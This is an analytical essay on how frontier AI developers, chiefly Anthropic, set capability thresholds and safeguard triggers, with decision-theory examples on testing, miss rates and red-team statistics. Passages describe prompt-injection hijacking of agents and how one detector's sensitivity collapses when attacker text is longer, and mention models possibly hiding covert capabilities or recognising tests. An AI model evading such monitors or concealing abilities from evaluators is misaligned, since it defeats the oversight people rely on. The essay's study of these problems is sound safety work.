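Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

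Under this first version, testers used evaluations specified in advance. They aimed for a sixfold buffer between the model and the capability threshold, measured by how far developers scale up a model. In screening terms, this buffer sets a deliberately low cutoff.

A buffer like this works only if someone can predict how much more capable a scaled-up model will be. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, because it couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques and had relied on rough estimates instead. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low, but leaving out these techniques can only lower a model's score, which has the same effect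 as raising the cutoff.

In Version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the fixed buffer and the prespecified tests. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it dropped the tests because they might miss new risks or be too conservative, and because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It dropped the fixed buffer because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Its staff would instead have to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds.

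The same revision also changed the threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Reaching this threshold would previously have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had first considered did not call for them, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. In medical terms, this changed the definition of the disease, while dropping the buffer changed the cutoff.

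Asking for an affirmative case also reversed the default. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. Otherwise, the company had to apply the stronger ASL-3 safeguards and confirm with a further assessment that these were enough. Doctors similarly use tests to rule out disease, as with the dementia screening cutoff of Zerenner and colleagues. But that cutoff had to meet numerical standards. Anthropic's rule had none, so one reader could take "sufficiently far" to mean a 1% chance of danger and another a 20% chance.

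### Safeguards without a finding of danger

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had ruled out that earlier models crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer do so for this one, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. Anthropic later wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it had "substantial uncertainty about whether they have definitively passed" them, so it took a precautionary approach. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous content.

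The National Research Council would have called this a suspicious cutoff, and it is easier to defend here than in polygraph screening, where a false alarm can end an employee's career. A false alarm about a model means that the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need and some biologists have harmless questions blocked, and Anthropic found that it could implement the safeguards at reasonable cost. By the formula for the threshold probability, a developer that acts on a 10% chance of danger treats a miss as at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio for a biological weapon, but Anthropic did not publish the probability that led it to act, so nobody can calculate the ratio it used.

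In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own, and how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it carried out much of the follow-up for a positive result despite recording a negative one. This is sensible when the follow-up requires few resources, because the exact position of the cutoff then matters much less.

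OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and both have since made decisions under the same kind of uncertainty. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards for its "High" level of biological and chemical capability. OpenAI said it was doing this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

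The developers differ in how they respond to an alarm. Google investigates before adding safeguards, like a doctor who tests before treating. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards first, which protects the public during a long investigation but weakens the incentive to finish it, since the safeguards are already in place.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous. It called this a "zone of ambiguity", and its main example was biology. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk was low, but passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

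Likelihood ratios show how a test can lose its value in this way. Suppose that 95% of models that could really help with an attack pass a quick biology test, and that 20% of harmless models pass it too. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous beforehand, failing the test lowers the chance to about 1.5%, and passing raises it to 54%. Now suppose that a new generation of models knows much more biology, and 90% of the harmless ones pass. Passing then raises the chance only from 20% to 21%, even though the test still catches 95% of dangerous models. The quick test of knowledge was useful mainly because weak models failed it. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either rate, but the pattern matches Anthropic's description.

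A harder test could restore the distinction, as a colonoscopy does after a positive stool test. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial for this purpose but found the results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial shows that an old model gives novices real help with a dangerous procedure, the finding very probably applies to a newer model that is better at biology. If the trial shows no help, the newer model could still provide it, so a slow study can rarely rule out danger in the model that the developer is about to release.

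The ambiguity also undermined one of the policy's original aims. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but in practice its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for wider action. Low cutoffs usually have this drawback. A trigger that goes off whenever danger can't be ruled out helps protect people early, but it produces many positives that are only weak evidence of danger, so outsiders who are reluctant to act can reasonably ask for more evidence. A developer could use one trigger for its own safeguards and a stricter standard of evidence when it asks governments to act, if it had a test that could meet the stricter standard.

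### The 2026 revision

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. That version separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its competitors do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8 and has four capability thresholds.

| Capability threshold | Ability that counts | Anthropic's own plan |
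|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing one of the world's few leading specialists (hundreds, for example) on a well-funded weapons team | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
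| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Having enough access and autonomy that sabotage could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | Describe the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring in regular Risk Reports |
| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test models' alignment systematically |

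None of the four has a test score or a fixed margin. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, its experts weigh the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create the danger anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

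Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation, and requirements at higher levels that a single company may be unable to meet. On the last point, it cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would betray the policy's intention. It also argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

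In the new policy, Anthropic is more candid about measurement than it was in the old one. By its own account, it could not reliably tell whether a model was inside the old policy's sixfold buffer, so applying the buffer took judgement. Publishing the reasoning behind that judgement is better than presenting only a number, particularly if outsiders review the reasoning. Version 3.4 requires at least one external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report omits information that readers would need to assess the risk.

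The drawback is that outsiders can no longer tell in advance which result will lead to which action. With a fixed trigger, an employee or a journalist could compare a score with a published number. Now they have to judge the strength of an argument made by people whose company gains from releasing the model. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

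The zone of ambiguity also supports only part of the revision. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a reason to replace a test score with a fuller assessment, and perhaps to act at a lower probability of danger, but not to do less once the danger is established. The case for dropping the commitment to pause therefore rests almost entirely on the argument about competitors. That argument may be right, but better evaluations would not settle it, because it is about the downsides of acting.

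Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment, but whether that part applies now depends on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own precautions are weaker.

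### A threshold met by expectation

The automated-research threshold is the most precisely defined of the four. Anthropic will treat it as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the second, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. The second situation also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

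Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Two such years would give an 81-fold increase, so doubling the rate would mean achieving that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

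Even this definition needed revision. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall rate of progress stayed the same. It decided that this would not count as reaching the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. It concluded that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

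The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it will "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how this wording became important in the company's S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace of progress and "what we expect from future models". Its observations of current models were not the basis for this decision.

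The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing its abilities and safety tests), Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

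Measurements had already come close to the threshold. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed an unredacted copy, thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In the policy's example, a factor of two means an 81-fold increase in scale, and a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold increase. No measure of AI progress is likely to be precise enough to tell these apart, so whether a trigger set at exactly two had been reached would depend largely on measurement error.

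Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for that measurement. Anthropic notes in the filing that much of the evidence on acceleration comes from lagging indicators. By the time a faster trend shows up in test results, researchers have already done the work that produced it, and perhaps some of the work on the next model. Forecasts therefore give the advance warning that the sixfold buffer was supposed to give. A doctor who treats a high-risk patient without testing also acts on a forecast. This approach is sound if the forecasts are reasonably calibrated.

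Outsiders can't check whether they are. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing some forecasts, on the grounds that publishing them could help other developers move faster. This trigger is still easier to check afterwards than those for weapons, because progress over the next few model generations will show whether the expected doubling arrived, though not how much of it AI caused. Anthropic also admitted that it had recognised a previous acceleration only after it happened, and developers rarely record that their own warning systems were late.

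The effects of the determination are less clear. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications, and some of the planned measures had begun long before, including the ambitious security projects, launched by April. The policy's strictest requirements also apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross this threshold, but Anthropic made its determination about a trend and named no such model.

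On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing down enough to steer safely, with legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks best, so the company could take these steps without any trigger requiring them.

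### Judgement without error rates

Version 3.4 contains no prevalence, cost ratio, sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Its numbers, such as the factor of two for progress and the factor of five for cost, define what counts as dangerous ability. They don't show how often Anthropic's assessments would miss that ability.

Anthropic's reports often state probabilities in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says in its section headings that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The headings on limitations acknowledge that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes, and that they might recognise tests more often than it expects. Both would lead to misses. Two readers could accept every argument in such a report and still disagree about whether to release the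 model, if one takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and the other takes it to mean 10%.

Anthropic's precautionary decisions resemble informal cost weighting more than any other approach used in medicine and security. The company accepts weaker evidence of danger when safeguards are not too burdensome, and its policy requires each Risk Report to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The National Research Council's committee reasoned about polygraphs in much the same way, but it wanted to leave the choice to public officials, whereas two people at Anthropic usually make the final decision about a model's risks.

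## The case for setting AI triggers by prevalence and cost

Under Anthropic's policy, experts judge how strong the evidence about a model has to be. Kaur shows how to calculate the required strength instead, from the probability that the model is dangerous and the cost ratio, L. A developer can learn something from the calculation even with only rough estimates of both.

### Kaur's rule

Suppose a developer has tested a model and must decide whether to release it without extra safeguards. The formula for the threshold probability applies here too, with unnecessary safeguards as the false alarm and the release of a dangerous model without them as the miss. Going without safeguards makes sense only if the probability of danger, given the test results, is at most 1/(1 + L). In odds, this means

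odds of danger after testing ≤ 1/L

These odds equal the prior odds (the odds before testing) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the results, so

likelihood ratio of the results ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

Kaur states the rule for choosing between deploying a model and delaying it, but the same algebra applies to any precaution that is costly if it proves unnecessary.

A test result is *clean* if testers fail to draw out the dangerous ability. Its likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the specificity, and a smaller ratio is more reassuring. If the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, the prior odds are 1 to 9. With an L of 1,000, the results need a likelihood ratio of 0.009 or less, which means they must be at least 111 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

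In Kaur's invented example, a testing campaign succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A success on a safe model is a false alarm, which might happen if the testers mistake a useless answer for a dangerous one. Each clean campaign, meaning one without a success, has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, for the model being dangerous.

| Clean campaigns | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds that the model is dangerous | Release without safeguards? |
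|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 to 9 | No |
| 1 | 0.111 | 1 to 81 | No |
| 2 | 0.0123 | 1 to 729 | No |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 1 to 6,561 | Yes |

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the campaigns are independent. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one campaign. A second campaign must start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks counting each prompt as a separate campaign is the most likely way for someone to misuse the method in a developer's favour.

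A successful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it cancels one clean campaign. A model that fails once would therefore need four clean campaigns instead of three. Requiring only one more would be too lenient if the testers could confirm that the model's answer works, because a confirmed answer is much stronger evidence of danger.

### Safeguarding every model, or none

As with a decision curve, we can compare testing with two policies that need no tests. In this example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The last three columns give the total cost of errors, measured in unnecessary sets of safeguards.

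| Release without safeguards if | Dangerous models released this way (of 100) | Safe models given safeguards (of 900) | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Never | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Two of two campaigns are clean | 1 | 171 | 271 | 1,171 | 10,171 |
| Three of three are clean | 0.1 | 244 | 254 | 344 | 1,244 |
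| At least four of five are clean | 0.046 | 73 | 78 | 119 | 533 |
| Five of five are clean | 0.001 | 369 | 369 | 370 | 379 |

When L is 1,000, relying on two clean campaigns is worse than skipping the tests and safeguarding everything. Requiring three is much better than either simple policy. The table excludes the cost of testing, but three campaigns would be worth running if their total cost were less than about 56% of the cost of an unnecessary set of safeguards.

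Requiring three clean campaigns is better than both simple policies for any L between about 2.4 and 6,561. People who disagree widely about how bad a biological attack would be could therefore agree to test models this way, if they accept the prior and the campaign's error rates.

The last two rows use the same test with different cutoffs. The score is the number of successful campaigns out of five, and the developer chooses how many successes count as a positive result. The developer should tolerate one success if L is 1,000 and none if L is 10,000. Its technical staff can work on making the campaigns more accurate without deciding where to set the cutoff, and its managers can change the cutoff without claiming that the test has improved.

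### What rough inputs can settle

With no test results, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a developer should go without safeguards only if the prior probability of danger is at most 1/(1 + L), or about 0.1% when L is 1,000. Above that, an untested model should have safeguards by default, and the developer needs evidence to remove them. If someone puts the chance of danger at 5%, this default holds for any L above 19, so they don't need to know whether L is 200 or 20,000.

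Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies the same reasoning to regulation. If scientific evidence provides no help in distinguishing harmful innovations from harmless ones, the regulator should block an innovation when the expected cost of wrongly allowing it exceeds that of wrongly blocking it, and allow it otherwise. Moderate versions of the two principles are compatible because each is right for a different range of costs. When the expected costs are closer together and the science is informative, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

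The inputs also have a fairly small effect on how much testing is needed. In the example, a tenfold increase in L or in the prior odds adds about one campaign. With an L of 1,000, a model needs two clean campaigns if the prior is 1%, three if it is 10% and four if it is 50%.

Underestimating the odds can be much worse than overestimating them, however, especially for events that are very unlikely but very harmful. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a forum post that derives the cost-weighted threshold for disasters, illustrates this by comparing errors of a factor of 20 in each direction. The same happens here with an L of 1,000. A developer who underestimated the odds of danger twentyfold would stop after one clean campaign, and the total cost of errors for the 1,000 models would rise from 344 to 10,090. One who overestimated them twentyfold would only run a fourth campaign. This is an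 argument for rounding the prior up, but only where the expected harm from misses is greater than that from false alarms, because overestimating is the worse mistake where false alarms do more harm.

Some decisions also stay the same across many plausible inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest in which attackers and defenders both use AI, and compares releasing a new model to everyone with releasing it to defenders first. The uncertain inputs were drawn 150 times for each step from one model to the next, and releasing to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws. A simple choice between releasing and safeguarding leaves out this staged release.

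### Making the value judgement visible

A policy that leaves out the cost ratio still implies one, as the Youden index does. Vickers and colleagues point out that a predicted risk of 40% can't guide a decision if nobody knows whether 40% is high or low. People may also dislike the implied ratio once they see it.

Tuberculosis doctors, for example, often have to decide on treatment before they have a firm diagnosis. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found that calculations based on the harms of the disease and its treatment put the threshold for treating at around a 2% to 3% probability of disease. Most doctors, though, said they would treat only if the probability was at least 20% to 50%. The calculations imply that a missed case is roughly 32 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while the doctors' answers imply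 a ratio of only 1 to 4. The doctors aren't necessarily wrong, because they seem to consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than one caused by untreated disease, and the standard calculation leaves out this distinction. Writing the numbers down lets people discuss whether it should count.

AI policies involve similar disagreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in how willing they are to accept needless audits of harmless systems, or weak audits of dangerous ones. Two people who disagree about releasing a model might also share the same values but have different priors. If each states an L and a prior, they can see whether their values or their priors differ, and more evidence may bring their estimates of the danger closer together.

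### When testing can't change the decision

Pauker and Kassirer's testing thresholds also apply to AI models. If L is 1,000, one campaign is useful only if the prior is between about 0.01% and 0.9%. Below that range, the developer should release the model without safeguards even if the campaign succeeds, and above it, the developer should add safeguards even if the campaign is clean. Three clean campaigns can clear a model with a prior of up to 42%, or up to 7% if L is 10,000.

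For comparison, de Rooij and colleagues report a testing threshold of 0.08% and a test-treatment threshold of 23% for unstable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis.

A poor test can make the useful range very small. Kaur describes a campaign that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models but also on 85% of safe ones. Its success rate against dangerous models is as good as before, but a clean result now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.67. The example would require 12 clean campaigns in a row, which a safe model would produce about once in eight billion attempts. A developer with only this test should add the safeguards and spend the testing budget on a better test.

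### Detecting hijacked agents

Some AI screening tasks do have labeled positives. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested programs that look for signs of this in records of an agent's actions. The records were synthetic, so the researchers knew which ones contained attacks.

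One detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.879. At its chosen cutoff, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. About half of the test sessions contained an attack, but real attacks are probably much rarer. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the detector would catch 15 of them and raise 188 false alarms, or about 12 for each attack caught. Abbasi and colleagues also examined 11 earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of them tested the effect of varying that share.

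Twelve false alarms for each hijack caught may be acceptable. If reviewing a harmless session costs one unit, the detector is better than no reviews when L is above 12, and better than reviewing every session when L is below 173. A second detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of actions, would catch 14 hijacks and raise 44 false alarms. At these cutoffs, the first detector is preferable only if L is above 81, because it catches 1.8 more hijacks but raises 144 more false alarms.

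A security team can make this comparison because it has measured error rates and needs only the prevalence and L. But even rates measured on known positives may not hold elsewhere. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of deliberately hard-to-classify ones, so at 2% prevalence between 4% and 12% of its alerts would be correct, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. When the attacker's text was 1,200 characters longer, the detector's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3%. On records from another benchmark, a version of the detector flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of harmless ones, so an alert provided almost no evidence of hijacking.

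### Tripwires and limit evals

Developers need tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones much better than this. One proposal, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), starts with the dangerous ability and works backwards to the tests. Its *tripwires* are meant to limit the spread of weapons expertise without imposing costly measures on models that don't pose the risk. Each tripwire is an ability, so it corresponds to a capability threshold, not a trigger.

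Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. For help to a state's weapons programme, Karnofsky cites the precedent of the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

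Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers would use them as a guide for designing cheaper tests, each covering something a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval. A model that failed one of these tests would almost certainly fail the limit eval too, so the developer could stop there. If a model passed the limit eval, it might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical test left to show that. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

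In the example with a 10% prior and an L of 1,000, a single test can clear a model only if it misses fewer than 0.9% of dangerous models. An easy test of a truly necessary skill might achieve this, since a model without the skill can't be dangerous in that way. A limit eval that missed one in ten dangerous models could not clear a model by itself, even if no safe model passed it. But a pass on the limit eval could be strong evidence of danger, while a pass on an easy test no longer is once most safe models pass it too.

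Karnofsky, who discloses being married to Anthropic's president, also uses costs to decide which abilities should be tripwires at all. Safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying beneficial uses. The proposed list focuses on threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, Karnofsky would skip the tripwire and add the safeguard as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible. Kaur's rule gives the same result, because a cheap safeguard means a high L and therefore a low threshold probability.

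This reasoning also helps with models that have not clearly reached a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels for models that remove some of the obstacles to making a weapon, even if nobody has shown that they can help with the whole process. The cost-weighted method can give each safeguard its own trigger. If L is 10,000 for monitoring users more closely and 100 for withholding the model from the public, a developer should start the closer monitoring at a 0.01% chance of danger and withhold the model at 1%.

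### The numbers a developer would need

To apply Kaur's rule, a developer first has to define the dangerous ability and the safeguard it is considering. It then needs these inputs.

| Input | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 9 | The odds that this model is dangerous, before the test results |
| Cost ratio (L) | 1,000 | The extra harm from releasing a dangerous model without the safeguard, divided by the cost of an unnecessary safeguard |
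| Sensitivity | 90% | How often a campaign succeeds on dangerous models |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | How often a campaign succeeds on safe models |
| Independent campaigns | 3 | The number of times testers started again from scratch |

L depends on how well the safeguard works. If the safeguard would prevent only half of the harm from a dangerous model, L is half what it would be for a perfect safeguard.

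Kaur wants developers to publish all five inputs whenever they cite a clean result as evidence of safety. To measure sensitivity, they would need a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability. An upper limit on the false-alarm rate is enough for a cautious calculation. In the example, three clean campaigns would still suffice if the rate were as high as 50%, although many more safe models would get unnecessary safeguards.

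An error in the sensitivity is far more serious. If each campaign really missed 30% of dangerous models instead of 10%, requiring three clean campaigns would let through 2.7 of the 100 dangerous models instead of 0.1. With an L of 1,000, the total cost of errors would be 2,944, more than three times the cost of safeguarding every model without testing any.

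## Whether a miss rate can be measured without real positives

In Kaur's example, three clean campaigns are enough to clear a model because each campaign would catch 90% of dangerous models. The 90% is made up. To measure it, a developer would have to run campaigns against models that everyone agrees are dangerous, and there are none. Security screening has long had a similar problem. Spies, bombs in hand luggage and smuggled uranium are too rare to provide a decent sample, so researchers have used volunteers, edited images and simulated radiation instead.

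### What harmless cases can show

A developer without positives can still test models that almost everyone considers harmless, such as those from several years ago. With enough of these models, it could calculate the false-alarm rate at every cutoff, but it couldn't draw the ROC curve without also knowing the sensitivity at each one.

Suppose a clinic in the running example has tested only healthy people and uses the cutoff of 1.65, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%. If sick people's scores are as spread out as healthy people's, the test's sensitivity depends on sick people's mean score, which the clinic doesn't know.

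| Mean score of sick people | Sensitivity at a cutoff of 1.65 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |

All three rows fit the clinic's data equally well. If sick people could deliberately lower their scores, sensitivity might be below 5%, worse than flagging people at random.

Results from ordinary patients don't determine the miss rate either. If the clinic flags 5.6% of them, the 0.6 percentage points above the 5% false positive rate could come from a prevalence of 1% and a sensitivity of 65%, or from a prevalence of 2% and a sensitivity of 35%.

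For AI models, even the false-alarm rate is open to dispute. If six of ten recent models pass a biology test, someone who considers all ten harmless will calculate a false-alarm rate of 60%. Someone who thinks four of the six are dangerous will calculate 33%, with a sensitivity of 100%. They disagree about the definition of danger, and more runs of the same test won't settle that. Using only old, weak models as negatives avoids the argument but gives too low a rate, just as testing healthy volunteers makes an Alzheimer's test look too specific. For this reason, Kaur considers the false-alarm rate harder to estimate than sensitivity.

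### What a run of failures proves

Developers often report that testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability and failed. Suppose they sent a model 520 prompts, the number in a public benchmark called AdvBench, and got no harmful answers. If each prompt had an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 520 failures would be (1 − *p*)^520. The highest value of *p* that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For *n* prompts it is

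upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The approximation is known as the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174.

The same formula applies to false alarms. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses it for a detector of AI-written text and calculates that the detector would have to process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The paper adds that the formula does not give the probability that the rate is low and can fail if several documents share an author.

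An upper limit of 0.57% may not be reassuring if attackers can keep trying. Someone who made 520 independent attempts on a model at that limit would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, which might be enough if they could recognise a correct answer.

Kaur also shows that a clean result becomes weaker evidence as the harm becomes rarer. The calculation compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often. The results below are for 520 prompts and assume a 10% chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous.

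| Dangerous model's rate of harmful answers | Chance that it gives none | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of danger after a clean result | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.8% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 9.8% | 13,862 |

A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have given at least one harmful answer. In the first row, even one harmful answer among the 520 would be mildly reassuring, because a dangerous model would average about five. In the last row, a dangerous model would usually give none. If its rate of harmful answers were below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer would not halve the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that for rare and catastrophic ones developers need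 a procedure much more likely to draw a harmful answer from a dangerous model, such as a campaign by skilled testers.

These figures also assume that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit would be roughly 2%.

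*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal one-sided test. The test initially assumes that the model's success rate is at least some safety threshold, such as 1%. Evaluators reject that assumption only if they see so few successes that a model at the threshold would rarely produce so few. With no successes, they would need 299 trials to rule out a rate of 1%. Testing ten abilities at once makes at least one wrong rejection more likely, and the simplest correction would raise the requirement to 528 trials for each ability.

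Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also developed a sequential version that lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. When they applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of missing abilities had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

Some reported zeros come from very few tasks or attempts. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one such claim from each of eight developers. Three of the claims included a count. The last column gives the result of the formula above, calculated as if every task or attempt were an independent trial.

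| Model | Result | What was counted | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each | 21% |

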